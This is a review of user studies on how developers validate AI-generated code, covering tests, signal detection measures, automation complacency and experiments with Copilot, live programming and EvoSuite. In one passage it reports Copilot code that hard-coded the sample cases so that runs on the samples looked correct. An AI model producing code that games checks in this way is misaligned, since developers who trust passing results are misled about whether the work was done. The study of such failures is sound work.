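# How developers check AI-written code, with and without tests: the user studies

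## How the studies define and measure checking

AI coding assistants use large language models to write programs from requests in ordinary language. They often also write tests, which are short pieces of code that run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with expected ones. The programmer still has to decide whether the program does what they asked for, which is called validation. Passing tests could make validation easier, because they show that the program behaves correctly on some inputs. They could also make programmers too confident in the program, and so less careful. Researchers have looked for both effects in laboratory experiments and in the records of real software projects, but their results are hard to compare without shared definitions and measures.

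### A wrong function that passes its tests

A unit test checks one small part of a program, usually a single function. It consists of an input and a test oracle, the part that states the expected result. The oracle is usually an assertion, a line that stops the run with an error if some condition does not hold. An example from Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, makes the limits of such tests easy to see. The request comes from MBPP, a public collection of Python exercises. It asks for a function that returns true if a string contains sequences of lowercase letters joined with an underscore, and false otherwise. Here is one possible answer, with two tests:

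```python
import re

def text_lowercase_underscore(text):
    return bool(re.fullmatch(r"[a-z]+(_[a-z]+)+", text))

def test_empty():
    assert text_lowercase_underscore("") == False

def test_two_parts():
    assert text_lowercase_underscore("aa_bb") == True
```

The function's pattern matches lowercase letters followed by one or more groups, each an underscore and more letters. Both tests pass, but the function also returns True for "aa_bb_cc", which has three sequences of letters when the exercise calls for exactly two. Deleting the last plus sign in the pattern would fix the function.

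The request never mentions "exactly two", so its wording is ambiguous. MBPP's own solution and tests, which the programmer does not see, determine the intended meaning. Researchers use hidden tests like these, called reference tests, to decide whether a program is correct. A faulty program counts as correct if the tests miss its fault, and a participant who reads an ambiguous request in a sensible but unintended way counts as having made a mistake.

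If the same assistant wrote both the function and its two tests, the tests are called bundled tests. The risk with bundled tests is that they and the code can rest on the same misreading of the request. Suppose the assistant adds a third test, which asserts that "aa_bb_cc" gives True. This input distinguishes a correct function from this faulty one, but the oracle (the expected result) is wrong, so the faulty function passes and a correct one would fail.

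### How tests reach the person checking

How much a programmer learns from a test depends a good deal on how it is presented. In the simplest arrangement, the assistant delivers the function with its two tests already passing, and the programmer has to think of the three-part string without help.

An assistant can instead offer tests for approval before it shows any code. In the workflow that Fakhoury and colleagues propose, the assistant generates candidate functions and tests in the background. It then shows the programmer a test, with one input and its expected result, and asks whether it matches what they want. If the programmer answers that "aa_bb_cc" should not return True, the assistant eliminates every candidate function that returns True for that input.

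Programmers can also write the tests themselves. The expected results then come from their own understanding of the task, so a misreading by the assistant cannot carry over into the tests. Programmers still need to think of an input that exposes the fault.

The last way to check code is code review. Before a change enters a shared code base, a colleague usually reads it as a pull request, a proposed change that may include tests as well as code. A pull request is AI-authored if an AI system wrote most of the change. The reviewer has to check the tests as well as the code, because there may be too few tests or they may check for the wrong result.

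These arrangements require different skills. Recognising that an expected value is wrong is easier than thinking of an input that would reveal a fault, so a good result for test approval is weak evidence of how well people check code that comes with passing tests.

### Errors, confidence and the trouble with accuracy

The false acceptance rate, or miss rate, is the share of wrong programs that a person judges to be correct, and the false rejection rate is the share of correct programs that the person judges to be wrong. Both rates also apply when the person judges generated test assertions.

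Overreliance is accepting an assistant's output when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. Both terms describe only the decision, so someone who studies a wrong program for an hour and then accepts it has overrelied just as much as someone who accepts it without opening the file. Trust is a state of mind, and it is harder to define. Khati, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping the Trust Terrain*, reviewed 18 papers on trust in language models for software engineering and 70 from the wider literature on trust. They concluded that the field defines trust loosely and measures it inconsistently. A questionnaire in which programmers rate their trust in an assistant therefore cannot replace a count of the wrong programs they accepted.

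Calibration is how well a person's stated confidence matches how often they are right. A programmer who says "90% sure" about ten programs and judges six of them correctly is overconfident. One who says "60% sure" about the same ten is well calibrated, though no better at finding faults. (In the trust literature, "trust calibration" means a match between a user's trust and the system's actual reliability, which is a different comparison.)

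Many studies report accuracy, the share of all judgements that are correct. This can mislead badly. If nine programs in ten are right, a person who accepts everything without looking scores 90%. Even with equal numbers of right and wrong programs, one accuracy score can cover quite different behaviour. Take two checkers, Ana and Ben, who each judge 30 wrong and 30 right programs:

| | Wrong programs flagged | Right programs flagged | Accuracy | d' | c |
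|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 21 of 30 | 9 of 30 | 70% | 1.05 | 0 |
| Ben | 15 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 70% | 1.28 | 0.64 |

Ana lets 9 wrong programs through and Ben lets through 15, with identical accuracy. The last two columns come from signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no judgements under uncertainty, which Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply to people who oversee AI systems. Let H be the share of wrong items that a person flags and F the share of right items that they flag. H is then one minus the false acceptance rate, and F is the false rejection rate. The two measures are

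d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve: z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. Suppose each program gives the checker a stronger or weaker impression that something is wrong. Sensitivity, d', is the distance between the average impression from wrong programs and the average impression from right ones, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is how strong the impression must be before the checker flags a program. It is zero when this threshold is midway between the two averages, positive for a lenient checker who flags little, and negative for a suspicious one. Ben is somewhat better than Ana at telling wrong programs from right ones, but he accepts more wrong programs because he needs more evidence before he objects.

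*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026) reports an experiment in which 290 people judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some of them saw recommendations from an AI system that was right 70% of the time. The groups did not differ significantly in overall accuracy or in sensitivity, which is the ability to distinguish sets that contain the theme from sets that don't. But people who saw recommendations needed less evidence before they declared a theme present than people who worked without AI help. Knowledge of the task predicted higher sensitivity but had no effect on the criterion, which is how much evidence people needed.

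*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that detailed accounts of earlier checking can make overseers reject more correct answers, though its overseers were five language models, not people. Each model accepted or rejected restaurant recommendations that came with more or less detailed accounts of how an assistant had verified them. The models rejected nearly all the wrong recommendations, whatever the account. But as the accounts grew more detailed, the share of right recommendations rejected rose from 58% to 96% in the most susceptible model, while two of the five models hardly changed. Checking code differs from this task in that the evidence exposing a subtle bug is seldom on display, as it always was here, and a test run gives evidence about at least one input, whereas an account of checking is only a claim. Still, the result is a reason to measure false rejections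 as well as misses.

When a study gives each participant only a few programs, some participants may flag every wrong one, which makes H equal to 1 and z(H) infinite. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to the count and 1 to the number of items, as *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) does for judgements of whether a teammate is human. Four catches out of four then become 4.5/5, or 0.9. With four wrong and four right programs, even a perfect participant gets a d' of only about 2.6, and one mistake changes the score a lot. Such studies therefore support firmer conclusions about groups than about individuals.

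### Automation complacency

The concern that people stop checking a machine that usually works predates AI coding assistants. Aviation psychologists use the term automation complacency for the failure to monitor an automated system adequately. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first empirical evidence that it affects performance. Forty people completed four half-hour sessions of a flight simulation, handling tracking and fuel management by hand while an automated routine monitored the system for malfunctions. The researchers measured how well people noticed the routine's failures. The routine's reliability either stayed constant or alternated between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people with the alternating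 one. When monitoring was the only task, people detected failures very efficiently, regardless of variations in reliability.

Given that last finding, laboratory studies of programmers may understate complacency. A participant with only one program to judge resembles the people in the single-task condition, who monitored well, while a developer with other work waiting is more like the participants who also had to fly an aircraft. The comparison is loose, because reading code takes far more effort than watching a gauge, and participants may run short of attention even with only one program to read.

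A later review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), concluded that complacency occurs in experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. The review links complacency to automation bias, the tendency to make errors by following an imperfect aid, and found that training and instructions do not prevent this bias. It can lead to errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the aid raised no alarm, as when a programmer accepts a faulty function because its tests pass. It can also lead to errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice, as when a programmer rejects a correct function because a badly written test fails.

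Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019), in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, describe the current understanding of complacency as a shift of attention away from the automated task. They point out that much of the earlier work is circular, because researchers who infer complacency from a missed error cannot then use it to explain why the person missed the error. Some researchers instead compare how often people check with how often they ought to, and eye-tracking studies have recorded where operators look. A high false acceptance rate is therefore not enough to show that programmers were complacent. The equivalent evidence would be how long they read the code, which inputs they tried, or where they looked.

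In *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) suggest other reasons why an aid can worsen decisions, based on their research into software that highlights suspicious areas in breast X-rays. The software reduced errors by some readers on some cases and increased them for others, and it could do harm even when readers openly distrusted it. Among other mechanisms, they suggest that false prompts use up time and attention, so the reader searches the rest of the image less thoroughly, and that a reader may become less cautious about borderline features the software has not marked. Similarly, a developer who spends an hour on a test that fails for no good reason could have less time to check the function.

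### When tests reduce accepted errors

Whether tests help overall depends on a balance between what they filter out and how people treat whatever gets through. Let s be the share of wrong programs that pass the tests, m0 the miss rate when people have no tests, and m1 the miss rate on wrong programs that pass. Suppose people reject every program that fails. Out of N wrong programs, they accept N × m0 without tests. With tests, only N × s wrong programs remain in play, and people accept N × s × m1 of them. Tests reduce the number of accepted errors only when

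s × m1 < m0

If people checking 30 wrong programs without tests have a miss rate of 0.5, they accept 15. If 20 of the 30 pass their tests, people who see the results reject the 10 that fail and accept 20 × m1, where m1 is their miss rate on the wrong programs that pass. Tests therefore reduce the number of wrong programs accepted only if m1 is below 0.75. At m1 = 0.6 people accept 12 wrong programs, and at 0.8 they accept 16, one more than without tests.

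The rate m1 can be higher than m0 even when people check just as carefully, because the two rates describe different sets of programs. Tests tend to eliminate the crude failures, which people would mostly have caught anyway, and the wrong programs that remain are harder to catch. Suppose that 10 of 30 wrong programs would fail the tests and 20 would pass. Without tests, people miss 2 of the 10 and 13 of the 20, so m0 is 15/30, or 0.5. With tests and the same care, they reject the 10 failing programs and again miss 13 of the other 20. Their m1 is 0.65, although they accept two fewer wrong programs.

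The fair baseline for carelessness in this example is 0.65, the miss rate without tests on the same 20 programs. If the miss rate with tests is between 0.65 and 0.75, people catch fewer of the faulty programs that pass, but the tests still reduce the total number of errors accepted. Above 0.75, people accept more errors with tests than without. The range is narrow because the tests filter out only two failing programs that people would otherwise have accepted.

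Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, set out the general form of this calculation for X-ray reading. They split the probability that a person misses a cancer according to whether the computer aid succeeded or failed on that case. The inequality above is the special case in which nobody accepts a program after the tests have exposed it. If programmers sometimes override a failing test, perhaps because they suspect that the test itself is wrong, the errors they let through also reduce the benefit of the tests. For a simpler model, in which the aid and the reader search independently, Strigini and colleagues add a covariance term that is positive when the same cases are hard for both. In the example of the 30 programs, if passing the tests had nothing to do with being hard for a person to catch, equally careful people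 would miss half of the 20 passing programs, or 10. They miss 13, and the covariance term accounts for the extra three, which they miss because tests and people tend to fail on the same programs.

There is evidence from medical imaging that computer aids tend to miss the harder cases. In *Validation of deep learning-based computer-aided detection software use*, detection software found 42 of 45 distinct abnormalities on chest X-rays but only 10 of 20 obscure ones, so 10 of its 13 misses were obscure. Overreliance can also raise the miss rate. *The message matters* (Patterson and Kunar, 2024) describes an established effect in which readers of breast X-rays make more errors when the computer aid fails. An m1 above m0 is consistent with either explanation, and only a comparison on the same items can distinguish them.

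Some leniency after a pass is also reasonable. According to *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023), a person who works with an automated classifier does best with two thresholds, one for items that the system flags and another for items that it does not. If 30 right programs are added to the 30 wrong ones and all the right ones pass, half of the 60 programs are wrong, but only 20 of the 50 that pass are wrong, or 40%. A sensible checker should therefore be a little slower to object to a program that passes, but a shift larger than the tests justify is overtrust.

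The condition is strictest when an assistant delivers code that already passes its tests. Every wrong program the programmer sees has then passed, so s is 1 and tests help only if m1 is lower than m0. The assistant may have discarded failing drafts, which is a real gain, but the programmer would get it even without seeing the tests. Showing the passing tests as well reduces accepted errors only if it makes people better at finding the faults that the tests missed.

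## How developers check assistant-written code when no tests come with it

When an assistant delivers a program without tests, a programmer can check it only by reading it or running it on their own inputs. The share of wrong programs that people accept without tests is m0, the baseline for judging whether tests help.

Early research mostly measured how long checking takes. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Hussein Mozannar and colleagues (2022) classified what 21 developers did while programming with GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests lines or whole functions inside the code editor. *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites their finding that the developers spent 37.99% of their time thinking about or verifying suggestions, debugging and testing, and editing code. Verification was the most common single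 activity, according to *Validating AI-Generated Code with Live Programming* (Ferdowsi, Huang and colleagues, 2024). Checking is therefore a large part of the work, but these figures don't measure how many faults it catches. Tang and Ferdowsi each ran an experiment that comes closer to measuring that.

### Telling people that a machine wrote the code

Tang and colleagues gave 28 people, mostly students, three small Java projects that contained code written by Copilot. One finds the path with the smallest sum through a square grid of numbers, another is a calculator with buttons, and the third manages the animals in a zoo. The researchers worded their requests to Copilot so that it would make typical mistakes. The nine pieces of generated code had 12 bugs in total, including one in the zoo project that gave a lion feathers.

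Participants had 20 minutes per project to find and fix the faults, and could use Copilot but not the internet. The researchers told 14 of them beforehand that Copilot had written the code, and told the other 14 nothing about where it came from. Eleven of the uninformed 14 said afterwards that they had not realised it was machine-written. A plug-in logged what participants did in the editor, an eye tracker recorded where they looked, and after each project they filled in a questionnaire about how demanding the work had been.

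The informed group repaired 57.7% of the bugs and the uninformed group 44.6%. If every participant is counted for all 12 bugs, that is about 97 and 75 repairs, each out of 168. The p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least this large if the information had no effect, was 0.04. The informed group did better on eight of the bugs, equally well on three and worse on one.

People who knew the code came from Copilot also reported more effort and looked at the text on the screen for longer, about 254 seconds per project compared with 207. They used the editor's search and navigation features more often (4.6 times per project compared with 2.8), but the p-value for that difference was 0.078, and several other differences were similarly uncertain. With so many comparisons, a few would look like this by chance. In discussing the experiment, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026)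 says that the label led people to search more, which gave them more evidence for their repairs, but was not itself a check on the code.

It is less clear what the informed participants were searching for. Tang and colleagues suggest that they concentrated on the prompts, which appeared as comments next to the code. But the paper also reports that this group spent more time on code relative to comments, which suggests the opposite.

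A bigger difficulty is that all the generated code was faulty, so information that merely made people more suspicious would have raised the repair rate. If some of the code had been correct, the same information might have led people to rewrite code that worked. The result could therefore mean that people got better at telling faulty code from correct code (higher sensitivity, in signal detection theory) or only that they became more willing to judge code faulty (a shift in criterion). Subtracting the repair rate from one also doesn't give the false acceptance rate, because a participant could notice a bug but run out of time to fix it.

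The logs and interviews also show how people check code without tests. Eleven of the 28 participants said they first read all the code to understand what it did. Many then ran the program, often after adding print statements, which display the value of a variable at a chosen point. They did this about 7.5 times per project, and used the debugger, which steps through a program line by line, only about 2.4 times. When code had too many faults to fix, some participants deleted it and wrote their own.

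Running the program did not always reveal problems. In the path-finding project, Copilot had hard-coded the sample cases in a series of if statements. Such a program can give the right answer for every sample without solving the problem, so someone who only runs the samples may see nothing wrong. One participant remembered noticing the fixed numbers and at first assuming they had some special meaning.

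### Showing the values as the program runs

Ferdowsi and colleagues tested whether people check code better when it takes less work to see what the code does. They built a Python editor with live programming, a feature that shows the values of variables beside each line of code and updates them after every edit. Eight people used this editor, and nine used a version without the display, in which they had to press a button to run the code and read its output. Fifteen of the 17 were students.

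Participants had ten minutes for each of two tasks, and the researchers supplied five AI-written suggestions for each. In the Bigram task, the program had to find the most frequent pair of adjacent letters in a string, with ties resolved alphabetically. None of the five suggestions was correct. In the Pandas task, named after a Python library for working with tables, the program had to compute statistics about dogs of three sizes, replacing each missing value with the average for that size. Two of the five suggestions were correct. The researchers then compared each participant's view of the final program with its actual correctness.

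| Task | Group | Checked successfully | Submitted a wrong program as right | Ran out of time while still checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bigram | Live values | 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Bigram | No live values | 6 of 9 | 3 | 0 |
| Pandas | Live values | 8 of 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Pandas | No live values | 6 of 9 | 0 | 3 |

The "successful" column includes people who correctly identified what was wrong with the code but ran out of time while fixing it. Ferdowsi and colleagues count the three wrong submissions as overreliance and the three timeouts as underreliance. "Underreliance" doesn't quite fit the timeouts, because people who haven't finished checking the code haven't rejected it.

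All six failures occurred without live values, but the groups were too small to rule out chance. Suppose three of the 17 participants were going to fail a task whichever editor they had. By chance, all three would be in the group of nine about 12% of the time and in the group of eight about 8% of the time. These probabilities add up to the p-value of 0.206 that the researchers report for each task. If nobody failed with live values, at least five people would have had to fail without them to bring the p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05. The researchers conclude that live programming leads to more accurate judgements, which is a stronger claim than the counts alone can support.

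The session recordings are more persuasive. The three people who submitted a wrong Bigram program had all chosen a nearly correct suggestion that didn't resolve ties alphabetically. One never ran the code. The other two tried only one suggestion, on the input the researchers supplied, and didn't notice that two letter pairs in it were equally frequent. One of them had relied on a code comment that incorrectly described the function as resolving ties alphabetically. In the group with live values, five of the eight spotted the problem because the display showed several pairs with the same count. Only one person in the other group found it that way.

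Participants also rated how strongly they agreed that their program was correct. On Bigram, the median answer for inputs they had seen was "strongly agree" without live values and "agree" with them. For unseen inputs, the medians were "agree" and "neutral". Neither difference was significant, but both suggest that participants without live values were worse calibrated, since that group submitted all the incorrect programs.

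On the Pandas task, people with live values reported lower mental demand, effort and frustration, and felt more successful. They also spent a median of 14% of their time in the panel where they could read the suggestions, compared with 30% for people without live values. On Bigram, reported workload did not differ significantly between the two groups. Ferdowsi and colleagues think that repair dominated this task because all the suggestions were wrong. Half of the people with live values had identified the fault but were still trying to fix it when time ran out, so the values helped them more with finding the fault than with fixing it.

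The proposed explanation is that live values make it less work to check code by running it. Without them, a programmer has to decide which values matter, add print statements, run the program and match each line of output to a line of code, then repeat this for each suggestion they want to compare. One participant did this for every Pandas suggestion and lost track of which ones had looked promising. With the live display, a click inserts a suggestion and shows its values. Earlier studies that Ferdowsi and colleagues cite found that programmers favour quick checks and run code less often than they glance over it because running it takes longer.

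This would explain why the display mattered more for some tasks. The Pandas task involved unfamiliar library functions, which are hard to understand by reading, and participants assumed the program only needed to work on one table. In the Bigram task, they assumed the function had to work on any string, so they paid more attention to the algorithm. In a less controlled charting task, live values made almost no difference to how long people spent reading suggestions, perhaps because the finished chart already showed what each line did.

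Even when running code takes less effort, the programmer still has to choose the input and work out the expected result. The supplied Bigram string happened to contain a tie. With a string without one, the live display would have shown nothing unusual. A person who saw the tie still had to remember the task's rule for ties. Live values are therefore closer to a test without an oracle than to a passing test, and people may look at them more carefully because nothing on the screen marks the program as correct.

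### Labels and complexity in a larger experiment

Singh, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) recruited 385 participants for *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions*, compared with 45 in total for the two experiments above. They studied code revisions, which are small proposed replacements for code that a reviewer has commented on. On platforms such as GitHub, a developer can accept or reject a revision with a single action.

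Each participant reviewed a set of changes and decided whether to accept a revision. The code was either simple or complex, and the revision was labeled as written by a human or by an AI. The researchers recorded whether the participant decided appropriately, accepted a wrong revision or rejected a correct one. Unlike Tang's experiment, this one separates the two kinds of error.

People accepted wrong revisions significantly more often when the code was complex. There was no statistically supported evidence that the label had an effect or that it changed the effect of complexity. The researchers had expected complexity to matter because it increases mental effort and uncertainty, which leads reviewers to rely on quick judgements and on whatever solution is in front of them. The result also fits the explanation from live programming, since complex code is harder to check.

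The experiment found no effect of the label, but it does not rule out a modest one. If the groups were equal in size and half the participants saw a wrong revision, about 96 people would have judged a wrong revision under each label. An experiment of this size would detect an increase in the acceptance rate from 43% under one label to 57% under the other only about half the time.

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) compare these results with Tang's in *Plausible Is Not Enough* and describe the evidence on labels as mixed, depending on the task and the outcome measured. The two studies' designs differ in at least two ways that could matter. Tang's participants had 20 minutes to search for faults and repair them, so extra vigilance could lead them to do more work and improve the code, whereas Singh's participants made a decision about a single revision. Tang also compared people who knew the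 code was machine-written with people who had no information about its origin, while Singh compared an AI label with a human one.

Some labels change decisions without improving them. Papotti, Paramitha and Massacci asked people to judge patches from automatic repair tools, which propose fixes for bugs. The researchers then told participants, sometimes falsely, that some of the patches came from tools specialised in security. Participants switched to those patches significantly more often, whether or not the patches were correct. They also found wrong patches easier to identify than correct ones.

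If complexity makes people miss faults, tests could be most useful on complex code, because a short test with one input and one expected value can stay easy to read even when the function is hard to follow. But people might also rely most heavily on a passing test when the code is complex, because checking the code itself is so much work. Singh's experiment did not compare reviews with and without tests, so it doesn't directly support either possibility.

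### Readable code and habits of acceptance

People often cite readability when they explain why they accepted or rejected code. Ten of the 17 participants in the live-programming experiment preferred Bigram suggestions that were short or readable. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), readability was the most prominent consideration for both accepting and rejecting changes. Participants explicitly referred to the AI in only 3.42% of their reasons, although some said they simply followed its recommendation.

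Readability is a poor guide to the correctness of machine-written code. Eleven of Tang's participants praised the style of Copilot's code, including its descriptive names and detailed comments, and some rated it above human code, even though every piece contained a bug. Several thought Copilot was more likely to make mistakes in logic than in syntax, so they concentrated on the logic when checking. That seems sensible, but it depends on knowing that a machine wrote the code, and most of the participants who weren't told never realised this.

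Acceptance also varies between developers. According to *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026), developers who had accepted a higher share of past suggestions tended to be more likely to accept new ones. They could be accepting out of habit, or they may get better suggestions because their work is easier or their requests are clearer. Acceptance records alone can't separate these explanations because they don't show which suggestions were wrong.

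### Developers who work with agents

The assistants in the older experiments wrote small pieces of code and were much weaker than today's. Ferdowsi's editor used a model called text-davinci-003, and sample log entries in Tang's paper date from autumn 2022. A lion with feathers is easy to recognise as a mistake once someone reads the line. The Bigram error is probably more like the faults that remain in good generated code, because the function works on most inputs and is described in a comment as handling the rest.

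Assistants can also do more of the job now, as a coding agent can inspect a whole repository (a project's shared files), change the code and open a pull request, with varying amounts of human direction. Reviewers in Rahman's survey said they gave higher priority to running agents' changes themselves than to running human-written ones, but the survey did not observe what they did. Direct observations from 2025 and 2026 cover students' trust in an assistant, the share of generated code that people kept, and their ability to explain it afterwards. None of the three studies below recorded how often users of agents read the code, ran it or looked only at test results.

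Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, followed 71 computer science students who used Copilot in a project of about 23,500 lines. The students answered questions about their trust before and after an introductory lecture, and again after spending ten days adding a feature. Their trust rose on average, but after the ten days they overwhelmingly stressed that a competent programmer still had to verify or correct Copilot's output. The questionnaire cannot show whether the students acted on that belief.

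The generated code that people keep is a more direct record of their behaviour. In *Cracking CodeWhisperer*, Javahar, Budhrani and colleagues (2025) logged the edits of ten students using Amazon's CodeWhisperer, which completes code as the user types. In the simplest tasks, the students inserted 702 generated lines, including comments, and 271 of them (39%) matched lines in the finished programs. Students often accepted a suggestion that was roughly what they wanted and then trimmed or rewrote it. Programmers who edit this way look at individual lines but do not necessarily check whether they are correct. Users have less reason to edit line by line when an agent delivers complete files, so these figures may be a poor guide to how people treat an agent's code.

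In a 2026 experiment, *More Code, Less Understanding?*, Martin-Lopez, Tufano and colleagues tested how well people understand code after producing it with AI. The 69 participants included students, researchers and 14 professional developers. Each did two programming tasks of up to 75 minutes, one with any AI tools they liked and one with none. One task was to write a program from scratch, and the other was to extend an existing one, for example by adding a high-score file to the game Snake. The researchers varied which task came first and which one allowed AI, so that practice, tiredness and differences between the tasks would affect both conditions about equally.

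After each task, a language model generated technical questions about the code the participant had just produced, and the participant answered in writing. The median share of correct answers was 100% after working without AI and 87.5% after working with it. But median task completion was more than twice as high with AI.

The loss of understanding may be larger than this result suggests, because at least half of the participants got everything right without AI and harder questions might have shown a wider gap. It may also be smaller, because people who had used AI had usually completed more of the task and so may have had more code to answer questions about. Participants could use any AI tool, from a chat window to a code-completion plug-in, so the result is not specific to agents. The study measured understanding immediately after the work, and someone who returns to the code months later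 may remember much less.

Martin-Lopez and colleagues did not ask participants to judge whether a finished program was correct, so the 12.5% does not measure an increase in the miss rate. Someone can fail to explain a design choice and still notice a wrong output. But some faults, such as the hard-coded answers in Tang's path-finding project, are visible only to someone who understands the code.

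## Developers given machine-generated tests, and reviewers shown tests first

Without tests, programmers have to come up with inputs that reveal faults on their own. Test generators can do this for them, and these tools existed long before language models could write code. Most of the controlled experiments on generated tests used these older tools. Participants usually wrote tests or repaired faults, which is related to validating code but is not the same task.

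### A test that records a fault

A traditional generator has no description of what a program is supposed to do. It chooses inputs, runs the program and adopts whatever comes out as the expected result. Suppose people may vote from the age of 18, but a programmer has typed `>` where the rule needs `>=`:

```python
def can_vote(age):
    return age > 18
assert can_vote(18) == False
```

The generator picked a good input, because 18 is the only whole-number age for which this function returns the wrong result. But it ran the faulty function, got False and wrote False into the assertion, so the test passes. If someone later corrects the function, the test will fail, and the correction may appear to have broken something.

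This test exposes the fault only if a person knows the voting rule, notices that the assertion contradicts it, and changes False to True. The corrected test then fails on the faulty function and passes on a correct one. The correction does not affect code coverage, the share of the code that the tests run, so a generator can achieve high coverage without exposing any faults.

Every wrong program passes the tests generated from it, so these tests can reduce the number of errors people accept only by helping them notice faults. The same is true of tests that an assistant's code already passes when it arrives.

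### The EvoSuite experiments

EvoSuite generates tests of this kind for Java classes, units of code that group data with the functions that use it. It combines and alters candidate sets of tests over many rounds, favouring those with high branch coverage, which is the share of possible decision outcomes in the code that the tests run. An if statement has two outcomes, true and false. EvoSuite then shortens the tests and adds assertions about what the class currently does. To choose the assertions, it makes small changes to the class and keeps the assertions that would detect them.

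*Does Automated White-Box Test Generation Really Help Software Testers?* (Fraser, Staats and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in which 49 people, mostly students, each had an hour to test one Java class, either by hand or starting from tests that EvoSuite generated. *Does Automated Unit Test Generation Really Help Software Testers?* (Fraser, Staats and colleagues, 2015) adds a second experiment, in which 48 other students each tested one class by hand and a different one with EvoSuite.

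Participants had to write tests and look for faults. Each class contained five faults, though participants didn't know the number. They had documentation of the intended behaviour and instructions that a test should fail if it reveals a fault. EvoSuite users had to generate tests first and could then edit, delete or add to them.

The choice of faults slightly favoured the tool. The researchers used small artificial changes to the code, and only those that EvoSuite's tests could detect when generated from the correct class. They counted a fault as found if at least one of a participant's final tests passed on the correct class and failed on a version containing only that fault. They also counted the number of wrong tests, meaning tests that fail on the correct class, as the unedited `can_vote` test would.

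The table gives the average per participant for each class. Option represents a command-line option, Rational a fraction, DocType a declaration at the top of an XML file, and ArrayIntList a list of whole numbers.

| Experiment and class | Branch coverage: EvoSuite / by hand | Faults found, out of 5: EvoSuite / by hand | Wrong tests: EvoSuite / by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, Option | 85% / 21% | 0.38 / 0.89 | 8.5 / 1.2 |
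| First, Rational | 87% / 83% | 2.29 / 2.60 | 5.1 / 2.8 |
| First, DocType | 15% / 24% | 1.00 / 1.00 | 2.5 / 0.8 |
| Second, Option | 82% / 19% | 0.33 / 0.58 | 10.5 / 1.6 |
| Second, Rational | 83% / 82% | 1.92 / 1.17 | 5.1 / 9.5 |
| Second, DocType | 81% / 27% | 0.83 / 1.00 | 3.2 / 2.1 |
| Second, ArrayIntList | 79% / 50% | 0.75 / 0.08 | 2.5 / 1.8 |

On Option, participants using EvoSuite achieved about four times as much coverage in both experiments as those without it, but they found fewer faults. Fraser and colleagues report that none of the differences in faults found was statistically significant. The experiments had at most 12 people per group, so they could easily have missed a modest benefit or harm.

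In the second experiment, twelve people tested each class with each method. Converting the averages into counts, EvoSuite users found 46 of a possible 240 faults, and people working by hand found 34. Most of the gap comes from two classes. On Rational, EvoSuite users did better, the reverse of the first experiment. On ArrayIntList, they found nine faults and the others found one. The five faults in this class together meant that adding even a single element to the list caused an error. Fraser and colleagues suggest that people working by hand struggled to find any way to use the class, whereas EvoSuite generated inputs without relying on assumptions about how a list should behave.

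Both groups missed most of the faults, and wrong tests help explain why generated tests didn't do better. In the second experiment, EvoSuite users working on Option submitted an average of about ten tests that a correct class would fail, compared with fewer than two for people who wrote tests by hand. Some wrong tests came from people's own misunderstandings, as the 9.5 for Rational shows, but EvoSuite users also started with wrong tests that the tool had generated.

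The tests may still be useful later. Many of the methods in a class contained no fault, and the generated assertions about those methods were correct, so they can catch faults introduced by future changes. To estimate how well the tests would do this, Fraser and colleagues planted many new faults in the correct classes, one at a time. In the first experiment, the EvoSuite users' tests for Option detected 51% of these faults and the handwritten tests detected 38%, but handwritten tests did better on the other two classes. In the second experiment, the differences were small and inconsistent.

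### Why people left wrong expectations in place

Fraser and colleagues found that the generated tests could have exposed about three of the five faults in each class if participants had corrected every wrong assertion. On Option, participants with EvoSuite found 0.38 faults on average, so they missed most of the faults they could have found just by correcting expected values.

Lack of time is one likely reason. On Rational, EvoSuite users spent 20 to 30 minutes studying the generated tests before they began testing in earnest, or roughly three minutes per test. In the first experiment, EvoSuite produced an average of 47 tests for Option. Reading them all at that rate would take more than two hours, and participants had only one hour.

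The tests were also hard to judge. In a questionnaire afterwards, participants agreed that confirming an assertion is easier than writing one, but many thought each test had too many assertions. EvoSuite also filled in text values with random letters. One test for DocType creates a declaration named "MGRFCXLD", changes the name to "MGRFCXLD", and checks that the name appears in a longer piece of text. Since the two names are identical, the test would pass even if the renaming operation did nothing. This is easy to miss when reading quickly, because the expected result is correct.

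In the first experiment, a configuration problem prevented EvoSuite from loading a file that DocType depends on, so many of the tests it generated expected an error that never occurred when participants ran them. Nobody reported the problem. Participants deleted five to ten tests in the first ten minutes, but most kept the rest and spent much of the hour trying to use them.

Fraser and colleagues conclude that testers trust these tools much as they trust a compiler, and that the trust is misplaced. The experiment gives only limited support for this. It didn't measure trust, and participants were told to start from the generated tests, which may be enough to explain why they kept working on them. The faulty DocType tests also failed visibly, so that accident is better evidence that poor tests waste time than that passing tests make people careless.

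In the first experiment, participants who tested Rational with EvoSuite tended to find more faults if they added more tests of their own, and fewer if they kept more of the generated tests unchanged. This is a correlation among seven or eight people, and the more capable testers may simply have written more tests.

### Debugging with generated tests

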